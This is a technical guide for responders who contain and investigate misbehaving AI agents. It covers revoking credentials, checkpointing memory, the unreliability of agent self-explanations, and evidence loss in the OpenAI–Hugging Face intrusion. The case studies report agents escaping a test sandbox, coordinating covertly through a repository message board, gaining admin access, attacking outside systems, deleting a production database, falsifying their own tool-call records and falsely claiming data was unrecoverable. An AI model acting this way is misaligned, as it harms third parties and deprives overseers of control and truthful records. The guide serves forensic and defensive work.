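*First Hours*, from AI Investigations, lists four ways to stop an agent, from the mildest to the most destructive, and advises using the mildest one that stops the harm. The June 2026 edition is version 0.1 and describes itself as "not yet battle-tested". Its advice is based on public accounts of incidents and ordinary investigative practice.

| Step | What stops | What survives | What may still be lost |
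|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke access at the service | New actions on that service | The agent's processes, memory and files | Older context, through compaction; notes that the agent rewrites |
| Disconnect the network | Calls to the model and to outside services | Local processes, memory and files | Open connections; memory, if the harness exits after repeated errors |
| Suspend the process | The frozen processes | Their memory and files | Connections that time out; remote sandboxes; provider logs |
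| Kill the process | The process, at once | Files already written; records held elsewhere | Everything that was only in memory |

Revoking access means cancelling the agent's credentials at the service that accepts them. Deleting the token from the agent's machine is worse because it alters the evidence and leaves other copies usable. AI Investigations prefers revocation because the agent keeps running with its memory intact. But a running agent keeps changing the evidence. Every refused request adds an error message to its context, which brings the next compaction closer, and the agent may rewrite its notes or look for another credential. It seems better to suspend the agent soon after revoking its access, even if the revocation has already stopped the harm.

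The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, suggests milder measures, such as switching the agent's tools to read-only or requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. It also advises making containment reversible. This is a reason to disable the agent's account instead of deleting it, since deletion may also remove the account's settings and history.

Disconnecting the network is useful when nobody knows which credentials the agent holds, because it cuts off every outside service at once. An agent that uses a hosted model also loses the model. Its harness may then wait, retry or exit, and if it exits, its memory is lost. Responders should find out in advance what their harness will do. Disconnecting could also trigger a deadman switch that wipes evidence, a risk Brezinski and Killalea warned about in 2002. In the web shop, disconnecting the company's server would leave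 the rented sandbox online, so a command already running there could continue.

Suspending a process freezes it with its memory in place. On Linux, `kill -STOP` does this without ending the process, by sending a signal that a program can't catch or ignore. It freezes only the processes the responder selects, so a shell command that the harness started earlier may keep running as a separate process. Freezing the whole container avoids this problem on one machine, but the web shop's responders would have to freeze both the harness and the sandbox. Neither action would interrupt a deletion that the database had already begun.

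Killing the process is justified when harm continues and nothing milder works, or when someone is in physical danger. AI Investigations asks responders to photograph the screen first if they can, and to record the exact time and who made the decision. It also suggests watching an active agent for 60 seconds before stopping it, if it is safe to do so, because the agent's behaviour is evidence. Waiting that long is hard to justify when the agent is taking destructive actions, since the agent at PocketOS deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

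These steps may not end the harm, because the agent may have created scheduled tasks, sub-agents, webhooks (addresses that other services call automatically) or new accounts that can keep working after its process stops. Responders should look for these immediately and record each one before disabling it.

### What kinds of credentials an agent holds

A program sends an access token with each request to a service. Most are bearer tokens, which anyone who has them can use. For years, Google's access tokens have lasted about an hour. Microsoft's have lasted 60 to 90 minutes by default. A refresh token lasts longer and lets a program get new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default for most applications, while Google's can last indefinitely if the program keeps using them.

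Cloud session credentials let a program act under a role in a cloud account, such as "database administrator". On AWS they consist of a key ID, a secret key and a session token. They usually last an hour, although administrators can allow anything from 15 minutes to 12 hours. Ordinary API keys often have no expiry date. Administrators can change many of these defaults, so responders should get the actual expiry time from the identity service's records or the token itself.

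Agents can hold more credentials than their operators remember. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw kept its model provider's API keys and OAuth tokens (which give a program limited access to an account) in one file, its Telegram bot token in the main settings file, and its WhatsApp credentials in a separate folder. Older copies of the settings file could also contain a bot token that still works. A responder who copies the whole OpenClaw folder, as AI Investigations recommends, therefore copies live credentials. The copy needs encryption and restricted access, at least until someone has revoked every credential in it.

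AI Investigations recommends an "access inventory", a list of every account, tool and permission the agent held. Responders can compile it from settings files, the services' permission pages and the operator's memory, then check each entry. The list shows which services the agent could have affected, including those where nobody has noticed damage.

### What to record when revoking a credential

A credential is also evidence of who gave the agent its authority and what that authority covered. If the web shop's token allowed the agent to delete any table, part of the fault lies with whoever chose the token's permissions. If the token allowed only reading, either the agent used a different credential or the database failed to enforce the limit.

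| What to record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| The token's identifier, or a hash of the token | Which log entries belong to it |
| The account or role, and who approved the access | Who gave the agent its authority |
| Scope, meaning the actions the token permitted | Whether the agent exceeded its permissions |
| Issue and expiry times | When the agent could have used it |
| Times, network addresses and actions in its use history | Whether anyone else used it |
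| Time of revocation and of the first refused request | When access actually ended |

Some evidence about an agent's credentials is easier to obtain before revocation. OAuth services can offer an "introspection" function that reports a token's scope, owner and expiry time. Under the standard, once a token is inactive, the service should report only that it is inactive. On many services, revoking an application's access also removes it from the user's list of connected applications, but responders can take a screenshot of that list beforehand in a few seconds.

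Responders should rarely copy a secret, such as a token, into the evidence folder. Anyone who can open the folder could then act as the agent, and the service's logs might not distinguish that person from the agent. *CUSTOS* (Srinivasan and Paramadilok, 2026) proposes keeping a hash of the token instead. A hash is a short code calculated from the token, and nobody can feasibly recover a long random token from it. Investigators who later find a token in a script can hash it and check whether the two codes match.

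Many access tokens are encoded but not encrypted, so they can be read without a secret key. A responder can decode one on a secure machine to find its identifier and expiry time. Pasting it into a decoding website would give the site's operator a working credential.

If the agent is still causing harm, responders should not delay revocation for any of this record-keeping. The identity service's logs will usually show when it issued the token and to whom, but the company may not be able to recover another deleted table. If a second responder is available, they can photograph the permission page while the first prepares the revocation.

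### When a revoked token still works

A service can check an access token in two ways. It can query the identity service at each request, so revocation takes effect almost immediately. Or it can verify the token's digital signature and expiry time itself, which is faster but doesn't detect revocation. Suppose the web shop revokes its agent's token at 14:36, and the token expires at 15:00. If the database verifies tokens itself, the agent can keep using the token for another 24 minutes.

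Access can also outlast a revocation for other reasons:

- The service may remember an earlier approval for a few minutes.
- A database may check the credential only when a connection opens, so an open connection keeps working.
- The agent may have a refresh token, or an API key that it created before anyone noticed the problem.
- An administrator may be unable to cancel one set of credentials individually. With AWS role credentials, the usual remedy is a rule that refuses every session issued before a chosen time.

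The web shop's responders should therefore also disable the agent's database account and close its open connections. The database's list of current connections shows when each one began, where it came from and, in PostgreSQL, its latest query. An entry disappears when its connection closes, so responders should save the list first unless the agent is still deleting data.

A success message doesn't prove that the revocation worked. Under the OAuth standard, a service returns the same success code whether it has revoked a valid token or received an invalid one, so a responder who pastes in the wrong token gets no warning. The service's logs are a better check, because they show whether the service has started refusing the agent's requests. Responders shouldn't test the token by using it, since this would add their own activity to the logs under the agent's name.

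### How to save a frozen agent

A frozen agent's memory lasts only as long as its process and the machine underneath, so the next task is to copy it. The simplest method is a process dump. The Linux tool `gcore` pauses one process, writes its memory to a file and releases it. An examiner can search the file for text from the conversation but can't restart the agent from it. Brezinski and Killalea listed `gcore` among responders' tools in 2002 and recommended keeping such tools on read-only media, because the copies on an affected machine may be untrustworthy. This precaution is sensible if the agent could run shell commands.

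A container checkpoint saves much more. CRIU, a Linux tool that Docker also uses for its checkpoints, saves the process tree, memory, open file handles and the settings that isolate the container, as *TClone* (2026), a paper on copying agents' desktops, explains. It works roughly like this:

1. CRIU freezes all the processes in the container so that they can't change while it reads them.
2. It records how the processes relate to one another and which files and connections they have open.
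3. It copies their memory and processor registers into image files.
4. It ends the processes, unless the responder has told it to leave them stopped or running.

The last step can surprise a responder who expects a harmless copy. Leaving the processes stopped is usually the best choice after an accident, because the agent can't do anything more and the responder can try again if the image is damaged.

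A virtual-machine snapshot covers the whole machine, including its operating system. The host pauses the virtual processors, saves the machine's memory and the state of its virtual devices, then leaves the machine paused or lets it continue. This is the most complete method because it includes data that the operating system is holding for the agent, such as a model's answer that has reached the machine but hasn't been read by the harness. A `gcore` dump would miss that answer.

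Memory and files have to come from the same moment. Suppose a responder saves the agent's memory, lets the agent continue and copies the disk a minute later. If the agent edits its notes in between, the saved memory predates the edit but the copied file includes it, and an investigator could think the agent had already read the new text. CRIU doesn't copy the container's ordinary files, and a snapshot from Firecracker, a widely used microVM program, doesn't include the disk. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a system for saving agents' state, pairs each process checkpoint with a file-system snapshot for this reason. Responders can do the same by copying the files while the agent is still frozen.

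Incremental checkpoints save only the changes since an earlier checkpoint. *Planarian* describes how one could also combine a new process's changed memory with older memory from an unrelated process that has exited. CRIU avoids this by making a full copy of any process that started after the earlier checkpoint. A full checkpoint is still safer for evidence, and skipping it saves little time.

AI Investigations advises responders who don't know how to take a memory dump to move on instead of spending the first hour learning. This is good advice for a small team, but the team can still preserve the memory by freezing the process and leaving the machine on, so that a colleague with the right skills can copy it later.

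### How long a capture takes

Two sets of experiments provide recent timing measurements. Srinivasan and Paramadilok tested ordinary programs and containers, not AI agents. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested sandboxes in which agents were repairing software.

| What they captured | Memory | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| One process, with CRIU | 256 MiB | 65 milliseconds |
| One process, with CRIU | 8 GiB | About 1.2 seconds |
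| A Docker container | 260 MiB | 160 milliseconds |
| A checkpoint, including safe storage on disk | 256 MiB | 1.2 seconds |
| An E2B sandbox, incremental snapshot | Not stated | 1.07 seconds |
| A CubeSandbox virtual machine | Not stated | 0.84 seconds |
| A DeltaBox sandbox | 8 GB machine | 11 milliseconds |

These capture times are short enough that a person who freezes an agent by hand has little reason to skip the copy. Responders should still plan for slower captures, since E2B estimates that pausing an 8 GiB sandbox takes about half a minute. The shortest times also exclude writing the image safely to disk, which took longer than the capture itself in Srinivasan and Paramadilok's tests.

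Speed matters most when a security tool stops programs automatically. In one experiment, Srinivasan and Paramadilok planted a secret in a container's memory, then started the capture and a forced kill at the same time. They lost the secret in all 1,000 trials because a direct kill took about 9 milliseconds and the capture took many times longer. When they made the kill wait for the capture to finish, they recovered the secret in all 1,000. A gentler stop signal was no safer if the program obeyed it immediately, because the program exited in about 10 milliseconds. Even a forced deletion through Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, left about two seconds, which was enough time for the capture.

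Delaying the kill does little harm if the program is frozen in the meantime. In a related test, waiting for the capture before killing the program added about 175 milliseconds. CRIU kept the program frozen for most of that time, which reduced its file-writing by 93% compared with an equal delay without a capture. If an agent were deleting 100 records a second, it would delete about 17 during an ordinary delay of this length and about one during the capture. When the program was allowed to resume while the image was being written to disk, the delay grew to 1.3 seconds and file-writing fell by only 12%. Keeping the container frozen throughout took about as long but cut file-writing by 98%.

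A company could instead take a checkpoint every second or two and kill a suspicious program immediately. Srinivasan and Paramadilok compared the two approaches in 200 trials each. In every trial, regular checkpoints captured data that had been in memory from the start, but they never captured the attacker's network connection, which opened shortly before the kill. A capture between the alert and the kill found both every time. An agent's conversation usually stays in memory for minutes, so regular checkpoints would probably preserve most of it, but they could miss the last tool call, which may be the one that did the damage.

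Delaying the kill doesn't help if the program destroys its own evidence, and in the same study a program erased its memory in about 3 milliseconds. It also doesn't help when security tools kill programs from inside the operating system's kernel, because those tools bypass the software that enforces the delay. Srinivasan and Paramadilok couldn't take memory checkpoints on the managed Kubernetes service they tried, so a company that rents its containers should check that its provider supports checkpoints before relying on them.

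DeltaBox is much faster because it saves only what has changed. Dong and colleagues found that an agent's average step changed about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files. They built it for agents that try several solutions and return to earlier points, and some of its savings would hinder an investigation. It can discard checkpoints from attempts that the agent will never return to, but an investigator may need those checkpoints. An optional setting skips the full checkpoint after steps that only read files. Checkpoints for such steps made up 77% of the total in one test, and restoring one means running the read commands again.

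### What a frozen agent doesn't preserve

Freezing an agent does not stop timers that run elsewhere. Its tokens still expire, the model provider still deletes old requests, and a remote sandbox may reach its idle timeout because the harness has stopped calling it. Suspending the web shop's harness without also pausing or copying the sandbox could therefore destroy the notes file 20 minutes later.

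Network connections can also be lost. The service at the other end may close a connection if it receives no traffic, and the connection will then be broken when the agent is restored. A checkpoint can record that a connection existed, along with its addresses, only if the connection was still open. In another test by Srinivasan and Paramadilok, a network monitoring tool triggered the capture. Every checkpoint succeeded, but the first one contained the attacker's connection in only 763 of 1,000 trials.

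A checkpoint's contents also depend on what its designers chose to include. DeltaBox keeps the connection to the model in a separate program so that the model can continue to answer during a checkpoint. That program isn't part of the checkpoint, so an answer waiting there would be missing from the saved agent. Dong and colleagues also point out that restoring a sandbox doesn't undo changes outside it. If the web shop restored its agent to 14:19, before the deletion, the customer table would still be gone.

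Investigators should revoke an agent's credentials before restoring its memory image, because the image can hold working tokens and the restored agent may resume halfway through a destructive task. They should also run the restored agent on an isolated machine that can't reach any live service.

### Why questions to the agent should wait

AI Investigations tells responders to wait before asking the agent why it acted, because the answer will contaminate both the record and their own memory of events. It allows them to make one recorded request for the agent to stop while they are already containing it by other means, and whether the agent complies is also evidence.

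Asking an agent even one question can trigger compaction of its context. Suppose the context holds 158,000 tokens and the harness compacts it at 160,000. An investigator asks which instructions led to a deletion, and the agent opens a log to check, which adds 4,000 tokens and takes the context past the limit. Unless the harness has saved the original messages elsewhere, the instructions the investigator asked about are lost. The agent may also edit files while investigating, or store its own guess as a memory.

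The answer may be invented as well. A model generates an explanation from the text currently in its context, as it does any other reply. If compaction has removed an instruction, the model can't report its effect, but it can still give a plausible reason. AI Investigations cites an incident at Replit, a coding platform, in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and that the lost data couldn't be restored. The second statement was false, and an operator who believed it might have stopped trying to recover the data, adding to the harm.

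The transcript and the services' own logs are more reliable than the agent's answer for finding out what else it changed. Reading a long transcript takes time, which is a reasonable argument for asking the agent immediately when responders urgently need to know. But a text search for tool calls is often quick. If responders do have to ask, they should save the context first and treat the reply as a lead.

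Questioning a copy of the agent later avoids most of these problems. The investigators restore the checkpoint or load the saved conversation on a machine that can reach only the model, then ask several fresh copies the same neutral question. Answers that disagree don't deserve much weight. If the copies agree on something specific, such as a policy file that the agent consulted, the investigators can look for that file in the transcript. Agreement alone isn't proof, because the same model may produce the same false answer each time.

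Investigators can also rerun a copy of the agent, which is a better test than asking it because it shows what the agent does instead of what it says about itself. Suppose they suspect that the note calling the customer table an "old test copy" caused the deletion. They run the agent from just before the deletion 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, using an imitation database. If it deletes the table 14 times with the note and once without it, the note probably made a large difference. The test requires the same model version and something close to the original context. It shows how the agent tends to behave, but can't establish with certainty what happened at 14:20.

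### What Article 73 of the EU AI Act restricts

AI Investigations tells responders not to patch, update or clean up an agent after an incident. It says Article 73 of the EU AI Act prohibits changes that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, and recommends treating this as the standard everywhere. The rule is sensible until someone has copied the evidence, but the law is narrower than the rule.

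After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk AI system must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider here is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. This article of the Act doesn't require the provider to wait for permission. It also requires the provider to investigate without delay and take corrective action, so it can't require a faulty system to be left unchanged.

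It is unclear whether the limit has any practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. In the amended text, most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 73 has no separate date. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. One could argue that Article 73 already applies, or that it has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect.

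Official guidance hasn't resolved this. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, but it excludes incidents with general-purpose models because a different article covers them. The final version had not appeared by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Providers of some systems built by the same company as the underlying model will report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority, but the same limit on altering the system applies.

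The limit probably doesn't apply to the web shop's agent, since maintaining a shop's software isn't among the high-risk uses the Act lists. For a system that is covered, revoking a token or freezing a process looks like containment, not an investigation that alters the system, although no guidance confirms this. Rewriting the agent's instructions to see whether the fault disappears is much closer to what Article 73 restricts. A provider that needs to make such a change quickly can describe the planned change in an incomplete first report to the authorities, which the article allows.

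## What had been lost when investigators examined real incidents?

Vendors document how long evidence should last, but how much investigators can recover after a real incident also depends on how quickly someone notices it and which records the companies hand over. After the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, outside investigators obtained records of just over 90% of the relevant agent activity, though it took them until mid-August. In other cases, the people affected heard nothing for two months or more, and by then default settings would have deleted much of the evidence.

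In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents began communicating with one another through an internal software repository and got around the controls. The report also states that, while trying to solve the tests, they attacked OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with such tests.

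### What Hugging Face could rebuild

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Three days later, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff had run AI analysis agents over this log to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, and the company says it would usually take days.

The staff had first tried commercial models hosted by other companies, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. Anyone who uses a hosted model to read a misbehaving agent's records could have their requests blocked for the same reason.

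Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. The accompanying replay page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, counts 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

Hugging Face learned of these actions mainly from evidence outside its own servers. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents had taken over a sandbox on a third company's infrastructure and used it as their base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. Its staff then matched the logged commands to records on their own platform and decrypted most of the encrypted material.

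Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions, but its summary doesn't give the total, so the share that disappeared is unknown.

Recovering the log also took some luck. The sandbox belonged to a Modal customer. Modal's sandboxes run for at most 24 hours, but the log covers almost four and a half days. Either the log was in storage that outlasted any single sandbox, or the customer was using a different Modal product. A plain Modal sandbox with default settings would have left little or nothing to retrieve.

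Without those logs, Hugging Face would have known much less about what the agents tried. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, and a failed attempt often leaves little trace on its target. The logs also helped investigators judge intent. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the technical account, said that every destructive call the agent made to a cloud service used a setting that simulates an action without carrying it out. Those calls did no damage, so an investigator who looked only for damage would have had no way to tell that the agent had considered destructive actions.

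Hugging Face also rebuilt the machines that the agents had compromised. Rebuilding is a normal way to remove an intruder, but it usually wipes whatever was on the machine. In its disclosure, Hugging Face doesn't mention copying the machines first.

### What OpenAI's records added

OpenAI held far more evidence than its victim did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices between the end of July and 16 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' full reasoning, and a dump of the agents' message board that OpenAI took on 20 July.

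Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had described its attacker as a single agent.

The reasoning also pointed to a different likely motive. Hugging Face inferred from the commands that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified the main motive as learning how the test was scored for about 60% of them, and as finding solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. They warn that the two motives were hard to separate and that they didn't check the classification closely. Even so, Hugging Face seems to have got the number of attackers wrong and their motive partly wrong despite having thousands of logged commands, because the evidence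 that would have corrected these errors was on OpenAI's servers.

Agents posted to the message board by creating entries in the internal software repository's cache. Nobody had designed the cache to preserve conversations, but the earliest posts were still there about 11 days later.

Most of the 1.2 million message entries in the dump were fragments of files. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files and could decode 4,489 of them. The other 1,366, or 23%, were incomplete or corrupted. Some agents seem to have stopped partway through sending a file, so the 23% doesn't measure decay.

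### How complete the transcripts were

To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues sampled 100 messages from the board, leaving out file fragments. An AI analysis agent then searched all the transcripts for the exact action that wrote each message.

The analysis agent found the action for 93 of the 100 messages. Wijk and colleagues believe six more came from agents in their set, or from scripts those agents had written, but the analysis agent couldn't find the actions. The remaining message had no identifiable author. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because many transcripts were incomplete.

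Because the sample was only 100, the 93 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97% for the true share. The test also measures only activity that produced a message on the main board. Agents communicated elsewhere too, including through files on outside services, although OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the repository.

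In three of the six partial matches, the transcript ended 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours before the agent, or a script it had left running, wrote the message. In two others, the message came from a period that a container reset had erased from the transcript. Wijk and colleagues couldn't explain the sixth.

Some of the missing endings may be important. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven of the coordinators that an AI model identified as most important to the attack had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably killed them, but don't know what. An unknown number of transcripts are cut short, so it is also unclear what final answers the agents would have submitted.

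In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some records of their own tool calls, in what appear to have been small tests.

### Why the first set of transcripts was so incomplete

The most serious gap in the early investigation came from which records OpenAI supplied, not from volatility. On their first visit, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 80 transcripts and some 150,000 message entries that OpenAI had reconstructed. OpenAI then added about 200 transcripts and the full dump. It had chosen the transcripts, roughly 285 in all, by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion.

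On their second visit, the investigators tested this set with the message-tracing method. They sampled 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face and could find the author for only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 such messages and traced 25% of them to the set. Allowing for messages the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the set accounted for roughly 30% of agent activity.

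Most of the other 70% was on OpenAI's servers. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search for any test transcript from the period that mentioned the message board. It found 1,196, some of which had been in the first set.

After the second visit, Wijk and colleagues were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. On the third visit, with the larger set, they learned that some agents had falsified tool records, and they could follow large joint projects from one agent to the next.

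A search for known steps finds the agents that took those steps but misses the agents that planned, advised or built tools for them. The results of a broad search take longer to read but show what the narrow search left out. An investigator who receives a selection of transcripts should therefore ask how they were selected before treating a gap as lost evidence. The investigator can check the selection with little effort by tracing a random sample of outside records, such as messages or database changes, back to the transcripts, without knowing what the missing transcripts contain.

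### What the container resets erased

Agents in the tests worked in containers that sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset also removed the agent's recent activity from its transcript and returned the agent's memory to that earlier point, but messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board.

Both sampled messages sent in erased periods came from one agent, which later mentioned in its reasoning that it saw messages it had written but didn't remember sending. That part of its work survived only on the message board.

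This loss was worse than an ordinary sandbox reset because it affected the transcript as well as the files. A company can't rely on its transcripts to back up its sandboxes unless it knows that the two are stored and restored separately.

Wijk and colleagues put the loss from resets at around 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had found the message board. They reached this figure in two stages:

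1. They took the resets whose length they could estimate fairly confidently and assumed that the others lasted about as long. Combining these lengths with the times of the resets gave a loss of 7.5%.
2. They decided that 7.5% was too high, and roughly halved it. OpenAI redacted their reasons to protect its intellectual property.

The lower figure fits the message sample, where resets explained two of 100 messages, but two messages from one agent are weak evidence. A reader who can't see the reasons for the reduction might treat 7.5% as a cautious upper estimate.

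The losses were also uneven over time, because the resets came in waves, with two large ones late on 10 July and early on 11 July. An agent had found working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, and the first successful exploit came at about 04:40 on 11 July. Some of the missing activity is therefore probably from the hours when the attack was developing. If so, an investigator would lose more of the explanation than the 3–4% average suggests.

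### How investigators put times back on the actions

The transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct when individual actions happened. Without those times, nobody could line up 1,300 transcripts with one another or with Hugging Face's logs.

The agents had often seen a clock, however. An agent might run a command that prints the date, or receive a web page whose header gives the time. Wijk and colleagues extracted these readings and checked that each one came from a live clock and fitted the order of the transcript. They then estimated the times in between by counting transcript entries:

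estimated time = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (n − n₁) / (n₂ − n₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the clock readings on either side, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of the entries that contain them, and n is the number of the entry whose time is unknown.

Suppose an agent sees the time 14:00:00 at entry 200 and 14:10:00 at entry 240. Entry 210 is a quarter of the way between them, so the formula puts it at 14:02:30. The formula assumes every entry took the same amount of time. If a command at entry 205 ran for eight minutes and the other steps took about three seconds each, entry 210 happened at about 14:08:28, so the estimate is almost six minutes early.

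Estimates for times before the first clock reading or after the last can draw on readings from only one side. In these cases, Wijk and colleagues extrapolated from nearby readings if at least four of them fitted a straight line well. Otherwise, they used the approximate start or end time of the whole transcript. They also adjusted for container resets, but OpenAI redacted the details.

They tested the method by hiding a known reading, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two, about 139,000 times.

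| Measure | Error |
|---|---|
| Median | About 12 seconds |
| 90th percentile | About 1 minute |
| 99.8% of tests | Within 5 minutes |
| Fifth-worst case | About 20 minutes |
| Worst case | About 9 hours |

These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because clock readings tend to cluster and most tests hid a reading that had close neighbours. Wijk and colleagues expect some estimates to be wrong by hours in long stretches without a clock reading and near the start and end of a transcript. They also date one falsified tool record to before the message board existed, and think the likely causes are a misordered transcript, a bad estimate or a mistaken classification. OpenAI separately checked the method by retrieving exact times for 20 actions. The clock readings were accurate to within seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes.

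That is good enough for an attack that lasted days. It would be much less useful for the PocketOS deletion, which took less time than the median error, although the order of actions within a single transcript would still be clear.

A harness can avoid the problem by writing a timestamp beside each entry. At about 20 bytes each, timestamps add about 200 KB to a transcript with 10,000 entries.

### Evidence that OpenAI's own response put out of reach

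OpenAI's response to the incident also limited what investigators could do. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI then deactivated, encrypted and restricted from research access. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The remaining 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still available.

Restricting the model ruled out rerunning the agents to test what had influenced them, though it was a sensible precaution for a model that had just taken part in an attack. OpenAI encrypted the model instead of deleting it, so somebody could in principle still run those tests under tighter controls.

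An earlier repair destroyed evidence altogether. Agents had been leaving one another messages in the same repository since May, and by 26 June some had gained administrator access to it. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. On 6 July, OpenAI moved to a fresh installation of the repository, which erased every message the agents had left in the old one.

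Wijk and colleagues saw no message board activity from 26 June to 6 July, and only one transcript from before the wipe. OpenAI assured them that no critical step was missing, but they had no records to check this against.

The two message boards used the same technology, but only the July board was preserved. OpenAI copied it on 20 July before anyone could wipe it, and outside investigators could study it in detail a month later. For the earlier board, investigators have a single transcript in which an agent describes finding it. Copying the earlier board's repository before replacing it would have preserved the messages and delayed the repair only by the time the copy took.

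The July copy may also be missing messages or contain altered ones. By 19 July, agents had administrator permissions on the computers that ran the repository, so they could probably have deleted or changed messages the day before OpenAI made the copy. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tried to delete messages earlier in the month, but they saw no attempt succeed. They think material tampering is unlikely, though they had no transcripts from the later period.

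### How long it took anyone to find out

Hugging Face noticed its attackers within about two days. Its monitoring software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the intrusion. Most of the break-in happened over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down.

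OpenAI took longer to realise that the attackers were its own agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's presentation at Black Hat, a security conference. On 16 July, after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI asked the company whether the incident affected OpenAI. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some leaked credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attackers had used them.

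Other incidents went unnoticed for much longer. In June 2026, OpenAI agents tried to use a product from the startup Parse. Parse's staff learned of this only on 11 September, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which three of them co-wrote. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and nobody told the government until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

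| Event | When it happened | Who found out, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, which cut off access on 13 July | 2 days |
| The same break-in | 11 July | OpenAI, which recognised its own agents on 20 July | 9 days |
| Agents writing to OpenAI's repository | From 8 May | OpenAI, which began investigating on 5 July | 58 days |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | June | The Australian government, in September | 63 to 121 days |
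| Agents trying to use Parse | June | Parse's staff, on 11 September | 73 to 102 days |

The ranges cover every possible date within the months given. The delays don't all measure the same thing. The Medicare figure is the time until the government heard of the breach, and OpenAI may have known earlier. The difference matters for evidence because the government had no reason to preserve the portal's logs before then.

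The slow cases seem to have caused little noticeable disruption at first. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and the agents at Parse don't seem to have caused any harm that its staff noticed. OpenAI discovered the misuse of its repository only when the repository stopped working. Customers report the outage when an agent deletes a production database, but an agent that reads something it shouldn't may leave everything running normally. Its transcript, its notes and the portal's logs then age without anyone knowing that they matter.

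Evidence left on third-party services can sometimes make up for what was lost. Parse's staff and their co-authors found that the agents had stored fragments of code in links on a public link-shortening service. The links were still available on 25 September, more than two months after the attack, and by then the team had decoded over 80,000 pieces of code from them. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it had found in its own investigation, but it hadn't known about that list of links. Responders couldn't have counted on finding this evidence, and the service could have deleted the links at any time.

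### What would be left after ten minutes, a day, a month and three months

The next table compares delays like these with how long an ordinary company's evidence lasts by default if nobody has acted to preserve any of it.

| Evidence | 10 minutes | 1 day | 1 month | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context in the harness's memory | Yes, if the process is still running | Only if the process has kept running | Very unlikely | No |
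| Sandbox memory | On some services | Only where the service pauses the machine | Rarely | Rarely |
| Sandbox files | On most services | On some services | On a few | Rarely |
| OpenClaw's runtime logs | Yes | At the deletion limit | Only if the agent has never restarted | Very unlikely |
| Model provider's copy of the requests | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Mostly at or past the limit | Little except flagged content |
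| Transcript on disk | Yes | Yes | At the limit for Claude Code and Gemini CLI | Possibly, with Codex or OpenClaw |
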